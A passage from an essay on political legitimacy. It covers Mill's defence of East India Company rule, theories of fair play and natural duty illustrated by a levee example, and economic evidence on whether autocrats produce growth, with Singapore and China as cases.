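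Mill thought the East India Company, a trading corporation that had conquered much of India, was such a body. He had worked in its London office since 1823. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament prepared to transfer the Company's territories to the Crown, and Mill drafted the Company's defence. His *Memorandum of the Improvements in the Administration of India during the Last Thirty Years* (1858) listed the Company's results: reformed land taxes and courts, new canals, roads, railways and schools, and the suppression of widow-burning, infanticide and slavery. The Company's petition to Parliament, which he also drafted, described its government as one of the most beneficent ever known. Parliament abolished Company rule later that year.

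Some of the improvements were real, but the Company was judging its own success. Its officials decided what counted as improvement, collected the evidence and wrote the report. Indians who disagreed could publish or petition, but they could not dismiss the officials, and no independent auditor could correct them. A famine around Agra in 1837–38, within the thirty years the memorandum covered, killed about 800,000 people. Later in the century, the Indian politician Dadabhai Naoroji used British statistics to argue that British rule was draining India's wealth and impoverishing the country.

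Mill also set no date for the despotism to end. He wrote in the *Considerations* that leading-strings are permissible only for teaching a people to walk alone, which implies that the despotism should end once they can. But he left the ruling country to decide when that was. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, in *Provincializing Europe* (2000), compared the position of colonized peoples in Mill's theory to being in an imaginary waiting room of history. British rule in India lasted another eighty-nine years after the memorandum.

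The lack of an independent judge is especially serious given Mill's argument in his third chapter that people will demand to govern themselves if their education succeeds. A demand for self-government is therefore the best sign that colonial rule has worked, but the colonial ruler has every reason to treat it as sedition. Mill also had to explain why absolute power, which he thought in the same chapter had made Romans passive, should make Indians active. He answered that peoples at an early stage need to learn some things, such as obedience to law, before they can practise freedom. To apply this to India, he had to place a society with ancient traditions of law and philosophy at an early stage. Jennifer Pitts, in *A Turn to Empire* (2005), criticizes him for sorting very different societies into the civilized and the barbarous.

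Kant had already considered the claim that some people are too unruly for anyone to treat as their rights demand, so a superior power should control them by whatever means work. He replied that a ruler who sets aside right and appeals to force invites the people to use force too. A defender of the Company could answer that Mill's despot aims to educate his subjects as well as control them. That answer works only if the despot does educate them and someone other than the despot can check.

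### The Gilley controversy

In September 2017 the journal *Third World Quarterly* published "The Case for Colonialism" by Bruce Gilley, a political scientist at Portland State University. He argued that Western colonialism had generally been beneficial by objective measures, and that most of its subjects had regarded it as legitimate. He thought critics should compare colonial rule with what would probably have happened without it. He also recommended that weak states revive colonial methods of government, and that Western countries resume some functions of government or even found new colonies.

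Thousands of people signed petitions against the article, and fifteen of the journal's thirty-four board members resigned, complaining about how the editor had handled peer review. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, answered that the article had gone through double-blind review. It then withdrew the article with Gilley's agreement because, it said, the editor had received serious and credible threats of violence. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of whether Gilley was right. The journal *Academic Questions* republished the article in 2018.

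On the facts, critics such as Sahar Khan of the Cato Institute accused him of playing down colonial atrocities and misusing the scholarship. His demand for a comparison is reasonable, but nobody can observe an uncolonized version of the same country, and the best substitutes have produced mixed results. In the 1840s and 1850s the British annexed Indian states whose rulers died without a natural heir, so chance partly decided which areas they ruled directly. The economist Lakshmi Iyer (2010) used this to study the effects of direct rule, and found that directly ruled areas later had fewer schools, health centres and roads than areas that had kept their princes. Since the princes were also under British supremacy, this is evidence against direct rule more than against colonialism as a whole. However, James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote (2009) studied islands where winds had affected how early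 Europeans arrived, and found that those with longer colonial histories are richer today.

The island result also shows why national averages can mislead. On many Caribbean islands, disease, forced labour and violence killed most of the original inhabitants, and colonists brought in enslaved Africans to replace them. High incomes there today do not benefit the people the colonists first subjected. Anyone who defends colonialism by its benefits has to say who received them, and why a gain to later generations should excuse killing and enslaving earlier ones. Some philosophers go further and hold that colonial rule wrongs its subjects even when it benefits them.

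Gilley also argued that subjects accepted colonial rule. He pointed out that millions of them moved to areas where it was stronger, sent their children to colonial schools, reported crimes to colonial police and served in colonial armies. But a parent may use the only good school in the district without thinking that its founders have a right to rule, just as Locke's traveller may use the road. Even sincere approval would show only that subjects perceived the rule as legitimate. Gilley himself wanted any new colonial arrangement to have the consent of the people it governed, and suggested that a country such as Guinea-Bissau might lease an island to Portugal. Such a colony's authority would come at least partly from an agreement, while the East India Company never had the agreement of the people of India.

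## 1955 to 1999: whether receiving public goods creates a duty to obey

Mill cited the East India Company's canals, courts and railways as reasons to leave it in power, but he did not ask whether the Indians who used them owed the Company anything in return. From 1955, philosophers in Britain and the United States took up that question, usually through small examples about neighbours. Most of them wanted to explain why citizens of a democracy should obey the law even though few have consented to it, but their answers also apply to usurpers. The difficult cases involve public goods, which are benefits, such as peace, that nobody can withhold from anyone else in the area and that one person's use does not diminish.

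### The levee

Suppose a river threatens a town of 1,000 households. A levee would cost $500,000, or $500 per household, and its protection would be worth $800 to each household. The town asks for voluntary payments. Any shortfall would lower the levee and reduce everyone's protection in proportion. A household that keeps its $500 therefore loses only a thousandth of its protection, worth 80 cents. This is true whatever the neighbours do, so each household does better by not paying. If they all reason this way, the town gets no levee, and each household ends up $300 worse off than if everyone had paid.

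Now a rich stranger arrives with a construction crew and armed guards. He asks nobody's permission, builds the levee at his own expense, then bills every household $500. He takes no profit, and a household that pays is still $300 better off than before he came.

The households clearly gain from the levee, but what they owe for it is much less certain. They might owe the money to the builder or to the neighbours who have already paid, or they might owe nothing. Even if they should pay the builder, he may have no right to give them orders about anything else. Hume's appeal to the usefulness of government explains why the town needs a levee, but it does not settle what the households owe or whether the builder may give them orders.

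### Fair play

In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their freedom, those who have followed the rules have a right that the others who benefit follow them too, even if nobody promised to. John Rawls named this principle the duty of fair play and added conditions to it in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). The scheme must be just, benefit everyone involved and need nearly everyone's cooperation. Cooperating must require some sacrifice from each person, and it must be possible to enjoy the benefits without cooperating. If these conditions are met, anyone who has accepted the benefits has a duty to do his part.

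Hart thought people owe this duty to one another, even if officials enforce it. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) regarded this as a departure from consent theory, in which a person owes obedience to whoever received the promise. On Hart's view, if 900 households have paid for the levee and 100 have not, the 100 owe their share to the 900, and the builder may at most collect it on their behalf.

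Simmons would say that the 900 have a complaint too, even though it is the builder who is $50,000 short. He imagined a neighbourhood that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although half the residents could water theirs without noticeably lowering it. A resident who turns on his sprinkler harms nobody, but he still takes advantage of neighbours who are letting their grass go dry.

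The greater difficulty is that the levee may not be a joint enterprise. The builder planned it alone, and many of the 900 may have paid because of his guards. Simmons thought the principle applies only where politics looks like a voluntary common venture, which restricts it to reasonably democratic countries. A defender of the builder could answer that people who pay under threat still bear the cost, and that a neighbour who hides from the collector leaves them to bear it. But that would mean the neighbour wrongs his fellow victims, which is an odd basis for the builder's authority.

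### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving it

Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, rejected the whole principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined that your 364 adult neighbours find a public address system, start a daily programme of records, news and funny stories, and assign each person, including you, a day to run it. You sometimes open your window and enjoy the broadcasts. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought you could refuse it, because you might prefer having neither the entertainment nor the work to having both. He concluded that people cannot "give people benefits and then demand (or seize) payment".

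Nozick suggested that the principle should at least require the benefit to exceed the cost. The levee meets this condition, with a benefit of $800 and a cost of $500. Nozick still found the condition inadequate, because someone who barely gains would owe as much as the most enthusiastic listener. Simmons answered that a fair share could be proportional to the benefit, so you might owe an hour at the microphone while an enthusiast owed a day and a half.

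Simmons's main reply was that Nozick's listener has received a benefit without accepting it. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the man has benefited, but nobody would say he accepted the benefit. Simmons contrasted this with a neighbourhood whose tap water is polluted, where the residents vote to dig a well and share the cost. One resident, Jones, denounces the plan and refuses to pay, but once the well is working he sneaks out every night to take water. Jones has never consented to the scheme, and could even shout his refusal as he draws the water. Simmons thought Jones still owes the others his share, because he has gone out of his way to get what they paid for.

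The example of Jones shows that fair play is a different principle from consent. But people can easily decline water from a well, unlike the protection of a levee. Simmons called benefits "open" if people cannot avoid them without changing how they live, and he noted that most of what governments provide is open. A resident can decide whether to ask the police to watch his house while he is away, but he cannot choose whether to receive the safety that their patrols provide. Simmons argued that a person accepts an open benefit only if she takes it willingly and knowingly, which means she must think it worth what she must do in return and understand that it comes from other people's cooperation.

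Few people meet both conditions. Simmons observed that even in democracies, citizens tend to think of public services as things they buy from the government with their taxes. Others barely notice the services, or think they cost too much. He concluded that fair play could explain the political obligations of very few people, and probably of nobody. On Simmons's account, households in the levee town that think they are buying protection from the builder have not accepted a benefit from one another, so they have no duty of fair play.

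Simmons discussed a tenant called Willie, who enjoys his neighbours' tidy gardens but will not help with the weeding, because he really would rather live among weeds than give up his weekends. Simmons thought that Willie owes no more than a travelling salesman who spends his working days in the same pretty streets. A household that would rather have a levee and pay for it than have neither cannot use Willie's excuse. It can object only that nobody asked it, and some philosophers doubt that this is enough to excuse it from paying when the benefit is one that people cannot do without.

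### Klosko on goods that everyone needs

The political theorist George Klosko dropped the acceptance requirement for such goods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of a community that organizes its own protection and a resident who finds it too burdensome to join. The scheme has sprung up around the resident, as the loudspeakers did around Nozick's listener, but Klosko thought the resident must still do his part because he depends on the others for his safety.

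In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), Klosko set three conditions under which people who merely receive a good have a duty to help provide it:

1. The good is worth what it costs them.
2. It is "presumptively beneficial", meaning that anyone needs it for an acceptable life, whatever else they want. Defence and public order qualify, and broadcasts do not.
3. The scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

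The levee meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on how dangerous a flood would be. If a flood would drown people, protection from it is as basic as defence, but if it would only ruin carpets, the levee is a sensible purchase that a household may decline. The $800 figure cannot settle this, because people pay that much for many things they do not need.

The third condition, fairness, is the most important for a self-appointed provider. The levee meets it at $500 per household, because the households benefit equally and together pay exactly what the levee cost. If the builder charged $799 instead, each household would still be a dollar better off than with no levee, and the builder would keep $299,000. A ruler who claims authority just because everyone gains could likewise take nearly all of the gain for himself. Klosko's fairness requirement rules this out, but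 in the levee town only the builder is in a position to apply it.

By Klosko's argument, the households would have to contribute to the levee if the flood is deadly. The argument does not establish a duty to obey a curfew that the builder announces the next day, unless the curfew is also part of providing something they need. Nor does it require them to pay the builder in particular. If the town council reimbursed him and collected the money, the households could do their duty by paying the council.

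Critics suspect that Klosko's argument no longer depends on fairness. The objection, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that he has shifted attention from people's enjoyment of benefits to the importance of the goods, so the real basis of the duty may be that people must help supply one another with essentials. For example, a household on a hill above the flood gets nothing from the levee, so fairness doesn't require it to contribute, but it may still have to pay if it has a duty to keep its neighbours from drowning. In *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, Klosko (2004) later combined fairness and the duty to help others with a third principle, the common good, so that different principles could support different state services.

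### Natural duties and rescue

Rawls had by then stopped using fair play to explain most people's obligations. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote that it is hard to see how anyone voluntarily accepts the benefits of a political system "into which we are born and begin our lives". He turned to what he called natural duties, which people have without doing anything to acquire them. One of these, the duty of justice, requires people to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us", and to help create just institutions where there are none, if they can do so with little sacrifice.

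Christopher Heath Wellman based a similar argument on rescue in *Liberalism, Samaritanism, and Political Legitimacy* (1996). It is normally wrong to take someone's car without asking, but not if a stranger is dying and there is no other way to get her to a hospital. Wellman argued that a state may likewise coerce people who never consented to it, because without a state the people around them would be in great danger, and nothing less than coercion would protect them. He did not think a state could justify coercing a person by the benefits to that person, because that would be paternalism.

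On Wellman's argument, the $300 a household gains is irrelevant. The builder may make the household pay only if its neighbours would otherwise be in serious danger and he cannot protect them by gentler means. He could more easily justify charging for repairs than for the original construction, because the levee is already standing and collecting money for its construction now would not protect anyone.

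Wellman's 1996 argument was only about permission to coerce, so it could justify the militia captain in marching the baker home without showing that the baker did wrong. In 2001 Wellman argued that people should also obey the law, as their fair share of the work of rescuing one another. The baker's staying in would rescue nobody, so this duty does not clearly apply to him unless fairness requires him to stay in because his neighbours do.

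### Which just institution?

A duty to support just institutions does not bind a person to one state over another. If France and New Zealand are both just, a New Zealander seems to have the same duty towards both. Philosophers call this the particularity problem, because political obligation is supposed to tie people to a particular state. Consent theorists avoid this problem because a promise is made to somebody in particular. Rawls tried to solve it by limiting the duty of compliance to institutions that apply to us, but he did not explain what makes an institution apply to someone.

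Simmons supported this point with a story about an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, set up in Montana by well-meaning people. The Institute circulates papers, finds jobs for philosophers and pays them unemployment benefits, and it distributes all of this justly. It then expands eastwards and sends Simmons a letter asking for his dues. Simmons is a philosopher, but he thought he had no duty to pay: "People cannot simply force institutions on me, no matter how just".

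Simmons then made the Institute more like a state. Social pressure forces all philosophers onto a reservation in Gary, Indiana, where the Institute enforces its rules with a squad of "hard-nosed Kantians", and the residents gradually come to think it has a right to do so. Simmons imagines being born there. The Institute now applies to him because of where he lives, but he saw no reason why being born somewhere, which is not something he did, should bind him. He accepted that an institution can bind people who have joined it, held office in it or accepted substantial benefits from it. But those acts already create obligations through consent or fair play, so a natural duty adds nothing.

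Jeremy Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, gave the fullest reply. He first observed that a just principle can cover a limited group. A father who divides a cake equally among his five children does no wrong to the boy next door, if that boy has had cake at home. Following Kant, Waldron argued that people must first settle their disputes with those they live beside, because those disputes are the most likely to turn violent. New Zealand's courts and tax offices exist to deal fairly with the claims of people in New Zealand, who must therefore accept their rulings. Everyone else has a weaker duty not to sabotage them. In 1985, French agents bombed a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour, and French officials then hindered the police investigation. They had neither consented to New Zealand's legal system nor benefited from it, so Waldron thought that only a natural duty could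 explain why obstructing it was wrong.

This still leaves the question of who may run the institutions of a given territory. Waldron required that an organization be just and effective, and that there be a good reason to recognize it ahead of its rivals. He called this last condition "legitimacy", a narrower use of the word than the moral right to rule. There should be only one such organization, because rival enforcers will fight and because some matters require everyone to follow the same rule. For example, a country can choose either side of the road for driving, as long as everyone uses the same side. Waldron thought that a state's being already "dominant and unchallenged in a territory" is usually enough reason to recognize it. If there are serious rivals, people may have reason to favour the stronger or the more popular.

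Waldron could then explain what is wrong with the Institute's letter. The Institute treats its members justly, but justice does not require anyone to give philosophers special help. If the people in Montana had instead founded the only effective organization for the homeless, and justice did require that help, he thought we might have to send whatever sum it asked for. He admitted that this conclusion is uncomfortable, but wondered whether the discomfort comes from our bad faith about justice.

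Of all these arguments, Waldron's comes closest to giving the levee builder authority of his own. If justice requires protection from the flood, and he is the only person providing it, the households must accept his supervision of the levee. But a usurper can make himself the only effective provider by breaking up every other organization in the territory, which leaves him dominant and unchallenged. Destroying just institutions would violate Waldron's duty not to undermine them, but once they are gone, that duty no longer requires anyone to obey them. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* raises a related objection on Simmons's behalf, that states themselves made the limited principles they then claim the right to administer, much as the Institute made up its own rules and told philosophers to comply.

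Waldron also noted that institutions distribute political power as well as money, and that most of us think they distribute power justly only if they settle disagreements by some form of voting. A usurper would find this requirement hard to meet. If voting is required, a ruler whom nobody can vote on fails the test of justice even when governing well in every other respect, so the natural duty would not require anyone to obey that ruler.

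### Simmons on justification and legitimacy

Simmons (1999) argued in *Justification and Legitimacy* that many of his colleagues had treated two separate questions as one. Justifying a kind of state means showing, against an anarchist, that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. A state is legitimate, in his sense, if it has an exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them obey, and to coerce them if they do not comply. Justification depends on the state's general merits, but legitimacy depends on its past dealings with each person it claims to rule, so a state can be legitimate for one resident and illegitimate for her neighbour.

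Simmons compared the state to a business. A company may be efficient, generous and useful to its customers, and the world may be better for having it, but none of this entitles it to make you a customer and send you a bill. Similarly, giving people benefits they did not ask for does not generally create a right to tell them what to do. Simmons granted that a state's merits give people a reason not to undermine it, and usually a reason to support it. But people might better fulfill a general duty to promote justice by sending money to a needier just state than by paying taxes at home.

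Simmons mentioned benevolent dictatorship as a case in which the two judgements may conflict. On his view, people might have good reason not to overthrow a dictator who has no right to their obedience. He also thought that even an illegitimate and unjustified government may do what anybody would be justified in doing, and gave the example of the Third Reich punishing rapists. The levee builder could therefore stop someone from blowing a hole in the levee without having any right to rule the town, since anyone would be justified in stopping them.

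Kant's followers reply that a state is unlike a business, because we cannot respect one another's rights without a state. Simmons answers that a state can protect its willing members even if some residents stay out. The levee example supports him as long as not too many households refuse to pay. If 50 refuse, the other 950 can cover the cost at about $526 each, well below the $800 the levee is worth to each of them. If 375 refuse, the remaining 625 would have to pay $800 each and would gain nothing.

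But once people may drop out freely, nearly all of them have a reason to do so, including those who badly want the levee. Simmons accepted this consequence and wrote that if an institution cannot survive without forcing unwilling people to take part, that is itself an argument that it has no right to force them. The town's 1,000 households may therefore have to go without a levee, even though every one of them would be better off paying for one.

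The best reply to Simmons starts from goods that need a single provider with power over everyone. A company can sell insurance only to willing customers, but a court cannot keep the peace if it hears a dispute only when both sides agree to attend. Showing that it is good to have a court that can keep the peace therefore also shows that it is good for someone to compel particular people who are unwilling. Suppose that the only route for the levee crosses one woman's field, and she refuses to let it through. Her neighbours can cover her missing $500, but the levee won't work with a gap in it. Anyone who thinks the town may build the levee to save lives must also think that somebody may overrule her.

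Simmons allowed that a state gains rights over people if accepting membership is the only way they can fulfil their other moral duties, and he called it an empirical question whether that is ever so. It is more likely to be so for courts, disarmament and a continuous wall than he supposed. But the case for overruling the woman supports only compelling her to give up a strip of land. It gives the builder no claim to anything else he may want from her, or to remain in charge if the households can elect a levee board that would look after the wall equally well.

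## 1959 to today: performance as a source of legitimacy, and how autocrats have performed

Simmons denied that a government gains a right to rule by being useful. People may still come to believe that a useful government has that right, and since 1959 social scientists have studied how far good results produce this belief. Some scholars of European politics went further and treated results as part of what justifies a government. Neither argument helps a ruler who fails to produce good results, so it also matters how often rulers who answer to no electorate have produced them. Economists have tried to measure this, mostly by looking at growth in income per head.

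### Lipset on effectiveness

In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset asked why some democracies survive crises that destroy others. He distinguished a political system's effectiveness from its legitimacy. A system is effective if it does what most people, and powerful groups such as the army, expect of a government. It is legitimate if it can "engender and maintain the belief" that its institutions are the right ones for the society. Lipset was therefore writing about perceived legitimacy, as Weber had.

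In the late 1920s the German and Austrian republics worked fairly well, although large parts of their populations had never accepted them. Both collapsed after the Depression made them ineffective. Britain and Sweden suffered too, but their people blamed the government of the day and kept the constitution. Lipset thought a well-governed colony was in the same danger as the two republics, and was less stable in the short run than a badly governed country whose people accepted its institutions.

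Lipset added that effectiveness can eventually produce legitimacy if it lasts for several generations, and that in the modern world effectiveness mainly means steady economic growth. A blog post that borrows his title, *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (2019), denies that Lipset thought effectiveness conferred legitimacy, and says it only helped a government stay in power without it. That is a fair account of what he thought a decade of effectiveness could do, but it omits his claim about several generations. By his standard, the AI-backed authority's twenty good years would be too short to make it legitimate.

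### Output legitimacy in Europe

In 1970, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf began dividing the case for democratic government into two parts. Input legitimacy comes from government by the people, whose preferences shape what it does, and output legitimacy comes from government for the people, whose common problems it solves. Lipset had asked what people believe, but Scharpf mainly asked why they ought to accept a decision they dislike. In *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (2007), he separated this normative question from the empirical question of what people believe and the functional question of what legitimacy does for a government.

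He thought the two parts supported each other in a democratic nation state, but that the European Union had to rely mostly on output, because its citizens barely think of themselves as one people and their votes do not straightforwardly choose its government.

In Scharpf's account, a usurper could not claim output legitimacy just by getting good results. He thought that institutions had to protect the common good from self-interested governors and lobbies, and in a nation state those institutions included elections. He also thought output legitimacy could not justify the European Union in overriding interests that its citizens cared about strongly, which is one reason member states kept so many vetoes.

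The euro crisis showed how easily a claim to legitimacy based on results can fail. Greek output fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013, and unemployment reached 27 per cent. Greek voters could dismiss their own ministers, but not the European officials who set the terms of the country's loans. In a 2012 paper on the crisis, Scharpf wrote of the "failure of output legitimacy" in the monetary union.

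In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) argued that Scharpf's scheme left out what happens between input and output. She called this "throughput", and judged it by whether officials work efficiently, account for what they do, act openly and consult the people affected. Like Scharpf, she offered it as a normative standard. She thought that good results can make up for weak participation, or the reverse, but that corrupt or secretive procedures discredit both. Even if the levee builder charges each household the right price, for example, nobody else can know it when he keeps his accounts secret.

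### Huntington's performance dilemma

Between 1974 and 1990, about thirty countries became democracies, starting with Portugal. In *Democracy's Third Wave*, Huntington (1991) argued that one cause was that authoritarian regimes had come to depend on successful performance, because democratic values were so widespread that the regimes had little else to appeal to. He called this the performance dilemma in his book *The Third Wave*, published the same year.

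Failure hurts such a regime more than it hurts a democracy. Voters who blame their government for a recession can elect another one and keep the constitution, but people who blame a junta can replace it only by ending the regime. Argentina's generals, who had already mismanaged the economy, lost the Falklands War in 1982 and were out of office by the end of 1983. Success also endangers such a regime. Officers who seize power to defeat guerrillas or stop inflation make themselves unnecessary if they succeed, and the educated middle class that growth creates tends to want a say in government. Mill had expected the subjects of any despot who truly educated them to want the same.

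Huntington was explaining why regimes fall, not whether they had any right to rule, but a similar argument applies to that right. If the militia captain may give orders because looters are killing people, his permission should end when the looters have gone.

Surveys give the second half of the dilemma some support. Democracy Digest's *Dictators' dual dilemma* (2020) reports on the Asian Barometer, which surveyed people in fourteen Asian countries between 2001 and 2016. The political scientist Andrew Nathan explains in The Strategist's *The dictator's two dilemmas* that in all but two of the countries, people with traditional values thought their regime more legitimate, whether it was democratic or not. People with liberal democratic values were more critical. A government that modernizes the country to win approval therefore weakens the traditional values that made its people approve. South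 Korea and Taiwan fit this pattern, since both grew rich under autocrats and began to democratize in 1987, but Singapore and China have not followed them.

### Singapore and China

Singapore's income per head was about $500 when it became independent in 1965 and more than $80,000 in 2023, not adjusted for inflation. About four-fifths of its residents live in government-built flats, and most of those households own them. Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister from 1959 to 1990, usually gets the credit.

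Lee came to power through a free election in 1959. His People's Action Party has won every general election since, most recently in May 2025 with about 66 per cent of the vote and 87 of the 97 seats. The votes are counted honestly, but for decades the party's leaders made elections unfair by detaining opponents without trial, suing them for defamation and keeping a tight hold on the newspapers. Singapore therefore has some input legitimacy, though people disagree about how much.

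China is closer to the case of the upright usurper. The Communist Party took power by winning a civil war in 1949 and has never allowed a competitive national election. According to the World Bank, the number of people there living on less than $1.90 a day fell by almost 800 million in the forty years after the party began its market reforms in 1978.

The Chinese Communist Party had already governed for almost thirty years before 1978. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialize at speed, tens of millions of people starved. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) puts growth at 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after he died. Anyone who thinks that performance gives the party a right to rule has to say when it acquired that right, and whether the famine deaths of 1960 count against it. Starting the record in 1978 makes the party's rule look better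 than it was, much as Mill's memorandum did for the East India Company.

Neither government relies on results alone. Lee said in 1992 that a developing country needs discipline more than democracy, but he and his successors also pointed to their election victories. Wang Qishan, who then ran the Chinese Communist Party's anti-corruption campaign, said in 2015 that the party's legitimacy came from history and the people's choice. The Chinese government's 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, calls the system democratic partly because it solves the people's problems. This treats good results as a kind of consent, although nobody asked the people whether they agreed to that.

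The political theorist Daniel Bell, the best-known Western defender of the Chinese model, made a more careful case for it in *The China Model* (2015). He argued that voters often choose badly, and that a large country does better to elect village leaders, experiment with policies in its provinces, and choose its top leaders by examination and by their record in lower posts. He called this political meritocracy. Bell admitted that China falls well short of the ideal, and he thought corruption could ruin the system. He also did not think good results would satisfy people forever, and suggested that the government might seek something like consent by putting the system to a referendum.

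The evidence that Chinese officials rise by merit is mixed. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their provinces' economies grew faster. But Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) studied who rose within the party's Central Committee, and found that connections to top leaders mattered and economic growth did not. In 2018 China also abolished the limit on presidential terms, which removed one restraint on a leader who no longer governs well.

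### How far to trust surveys in autocracies

A team from Harvard's Ash Center interviewed more than 31,000 people in China between 2003 and 2016. In 2016, 93 per cent said they were satisfied with the central government. Taken at face value, this is a higher level of perceived legitimacy than in almost any democracy.

Respondents may have been afraid to say anything else. Researchers can check this with a list experiment. They give half the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the party. Nobody reveals a view on any single statement. If the average is 1.5 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, about 60 per cent of people must agree with the sensitive statement.

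Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) tried this in China. More than 90 per cent of respondents expressed support for the party when asked directly, but support measured with the lists was between 50 and 70 per cent. The researchers regard even that as an upper limit, because some people may not trust the method. The gap was smaller in Russia in 2015, where Timothy Frye and colleagues used lists and found that most of Vladimir Putin's approval rating of more than 80 per cent was sincere.

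Fear does not fully explain survey answers in China. In the Ash Center's first survey, only 44 per cent were satisfied with their township government, so many people were willing to criticize at least local officials, who are a safer target than the leadership. A list experiment can uncover what people think, but it cannot correct for censorship by showing what they would think if they could read about the famine or compare their government with a rival. The surveys are reasonable evidence that the party has a great deal of real support, but they cannot reliably show how much.

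### Why famous successes mislead

People who defend autocracy by its results tend to cite the same few places: Singapore, China, South Korea and Taiwan. In *Benevolent Autocrats*, Easterly (2011) accepted that nearly all the greatest growth successes were autocracies, but showed why we can learn so little about autocracy from this. He classed a developing country as a big success if its income per head grew by an average of more than 4 per cent a year from 1960 to 2008, and as a big failure if it shrank by an average of more than 0.5 per cent a year.

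| | Big failure | In between | Big success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 10 | 70 | 9 | 89 |
| Democracies | 0 | 12 | 1 | 13 |

Nine of the 89 autocracies, or 10 per cent, were big successes, compared with one of the thirteen democracies, or about 8 per cent. With so few cases, those rates hardly differ. For a country choosing a form of government, they matter more than the fact that nine of the ten big successes were autocracies. All ten big failures were autocracies too.

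Autocracies dominate lists of growth miracles because growth varies more under autocracy. Suppose that autocracies and democracies both grow by 2 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points among autocracies and 1 among democracies. If growth follows a bell curve, about 16 in every hundred autocracies will grow faster than 5 per cent a year, and almost no democracies will. Almost all the miracles will then be autocracies, although neither system is better on average. Another 16 in every hundred autocracies will shrink by more than 1 per cent a year. As the NYU Development Research Institute's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* puts it, "for every Lee Kuan Yew, there is a Jean-Bédel Bokassa". Bokassa spent some $30 million of public money on his coronation as emperor of the Central African Republic.

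The failures are also easier to overlook. Easterly counted *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2008 and found an average of about 42,000 on each successful autocracy and 5,700 on each failed one. China's size accounts for some of the difference, but whatever the reason, a reader who judges by the examples that come to mind will overestimate how often autocracies succeed.

Easterly doubted that autocracy causes the extra variation. Autocracies are more often poor, at war or dependent on exporting a single commodity, and each of these makes growth erratic. Their statistics are also less reliable. When he allowed for all these factors together, he no longer found a clear effect of autocracy.

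### Whether the ruler makes the difference

A country may also grow under a good ruler without growing because of him. Comparing growth before and after a change of ruler doesn't show whether the ruler made the difference, since bad economies cause rulers to lose power. Jones and Olken therefore looked at rulers who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000, compared growth in the five years before and after each death, and asked whether the change was larger than usual for that country.

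Economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, but not detectably after the deaths of democratic leaders. There was also no detectable change after the deaths of autocrats who governed alongside political parties, which suggests that a ruler matters most when nobody restrains him. Replacing an autocrat with one who is better by one standard deviation raises growth by an estimated average of about 2.1 percentage points a year, which is a huge effect if it lasts.

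After autocrats died, growth rose in some countries and fell in others, and the average change was almost exactly zero. In Mozambique, growth went from minus 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel to plus 2.4 per cent after he died in a plane crash in 1986. The changes show that autocrats affect growth, but not that they improve it. Easterly also found that about two-thirds of a country's departure from average growth in the five years after a death disappeared in the next five. Singapore under Lee beat the world average by three or four percentage points a year for decades, far more than such short-lived effects can explain.

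In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (2020), Rizio and Skali examined 661 autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They counted how many had growth so far above or below the average for all countries that chance was an unlikely explanation. Chance alone should put 2.5 per cent of them, or about 17 rulers, in each group. About 22 rulers (3.3 per cent) had unusually high growth, a number too close to 17 to mean much, but about 45 (6.8 per cent) had unusually low growth.

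They then compared growth before and after the apparently good autocrats took office, and found no detectable change. Growth had already been high, and these rulers seem to have inherited it. Growth dropped after the bad ones took over.

This is good evidence against expecting a benevolent autocrat, but weaker evidence that none exist. Growth in poor countries varies so much that the test can detect only rulers who beat the average by a wide margin, and it can't distinguish a modestly good ruler from a lucky one. The result also depends a little on who counts as an autocrat. When Rizio and Skali left out partly democratic regimes, the share of autocrats with unusually high growth rose to 4.7 per cent, which is borderline. *Shrinking dictators*, by Easterly and Pennings, concludes that even if leaders do affect growth, the average growth rate during a leader's time in office is very weak evidence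 of what that leader contributed, which is a problem for both admirers and critics of autocrats.

Economists have also asked why an autocrat would make a country rich. Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who settles down and expects to keep taxing the same people has an interest in their prosperity, while one who expects to leave soon will take everything. Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu argued that autocracies do well when a ruling group is secure enough to dismiss a leader who fails, which makes the successful autocrat partly accountable to that group, though not to the people.

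In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) separate regimes built around one person from other autocracies, and attribute the penalty in growth to personal rule. Millemaci (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, also considers wider measures of development. Millemaci finds that autocracy offers a risky chance of spectacular growth, but no similar chance of spectacular success on the wider measures. Democracies are at least as likely as autocracies to reach any given standard of long-term development. Millemaci concludes that the rulers of fast-growing autocracies were probably serving their own interests rather than being unusually benevolent.

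### What happens when countries democratize

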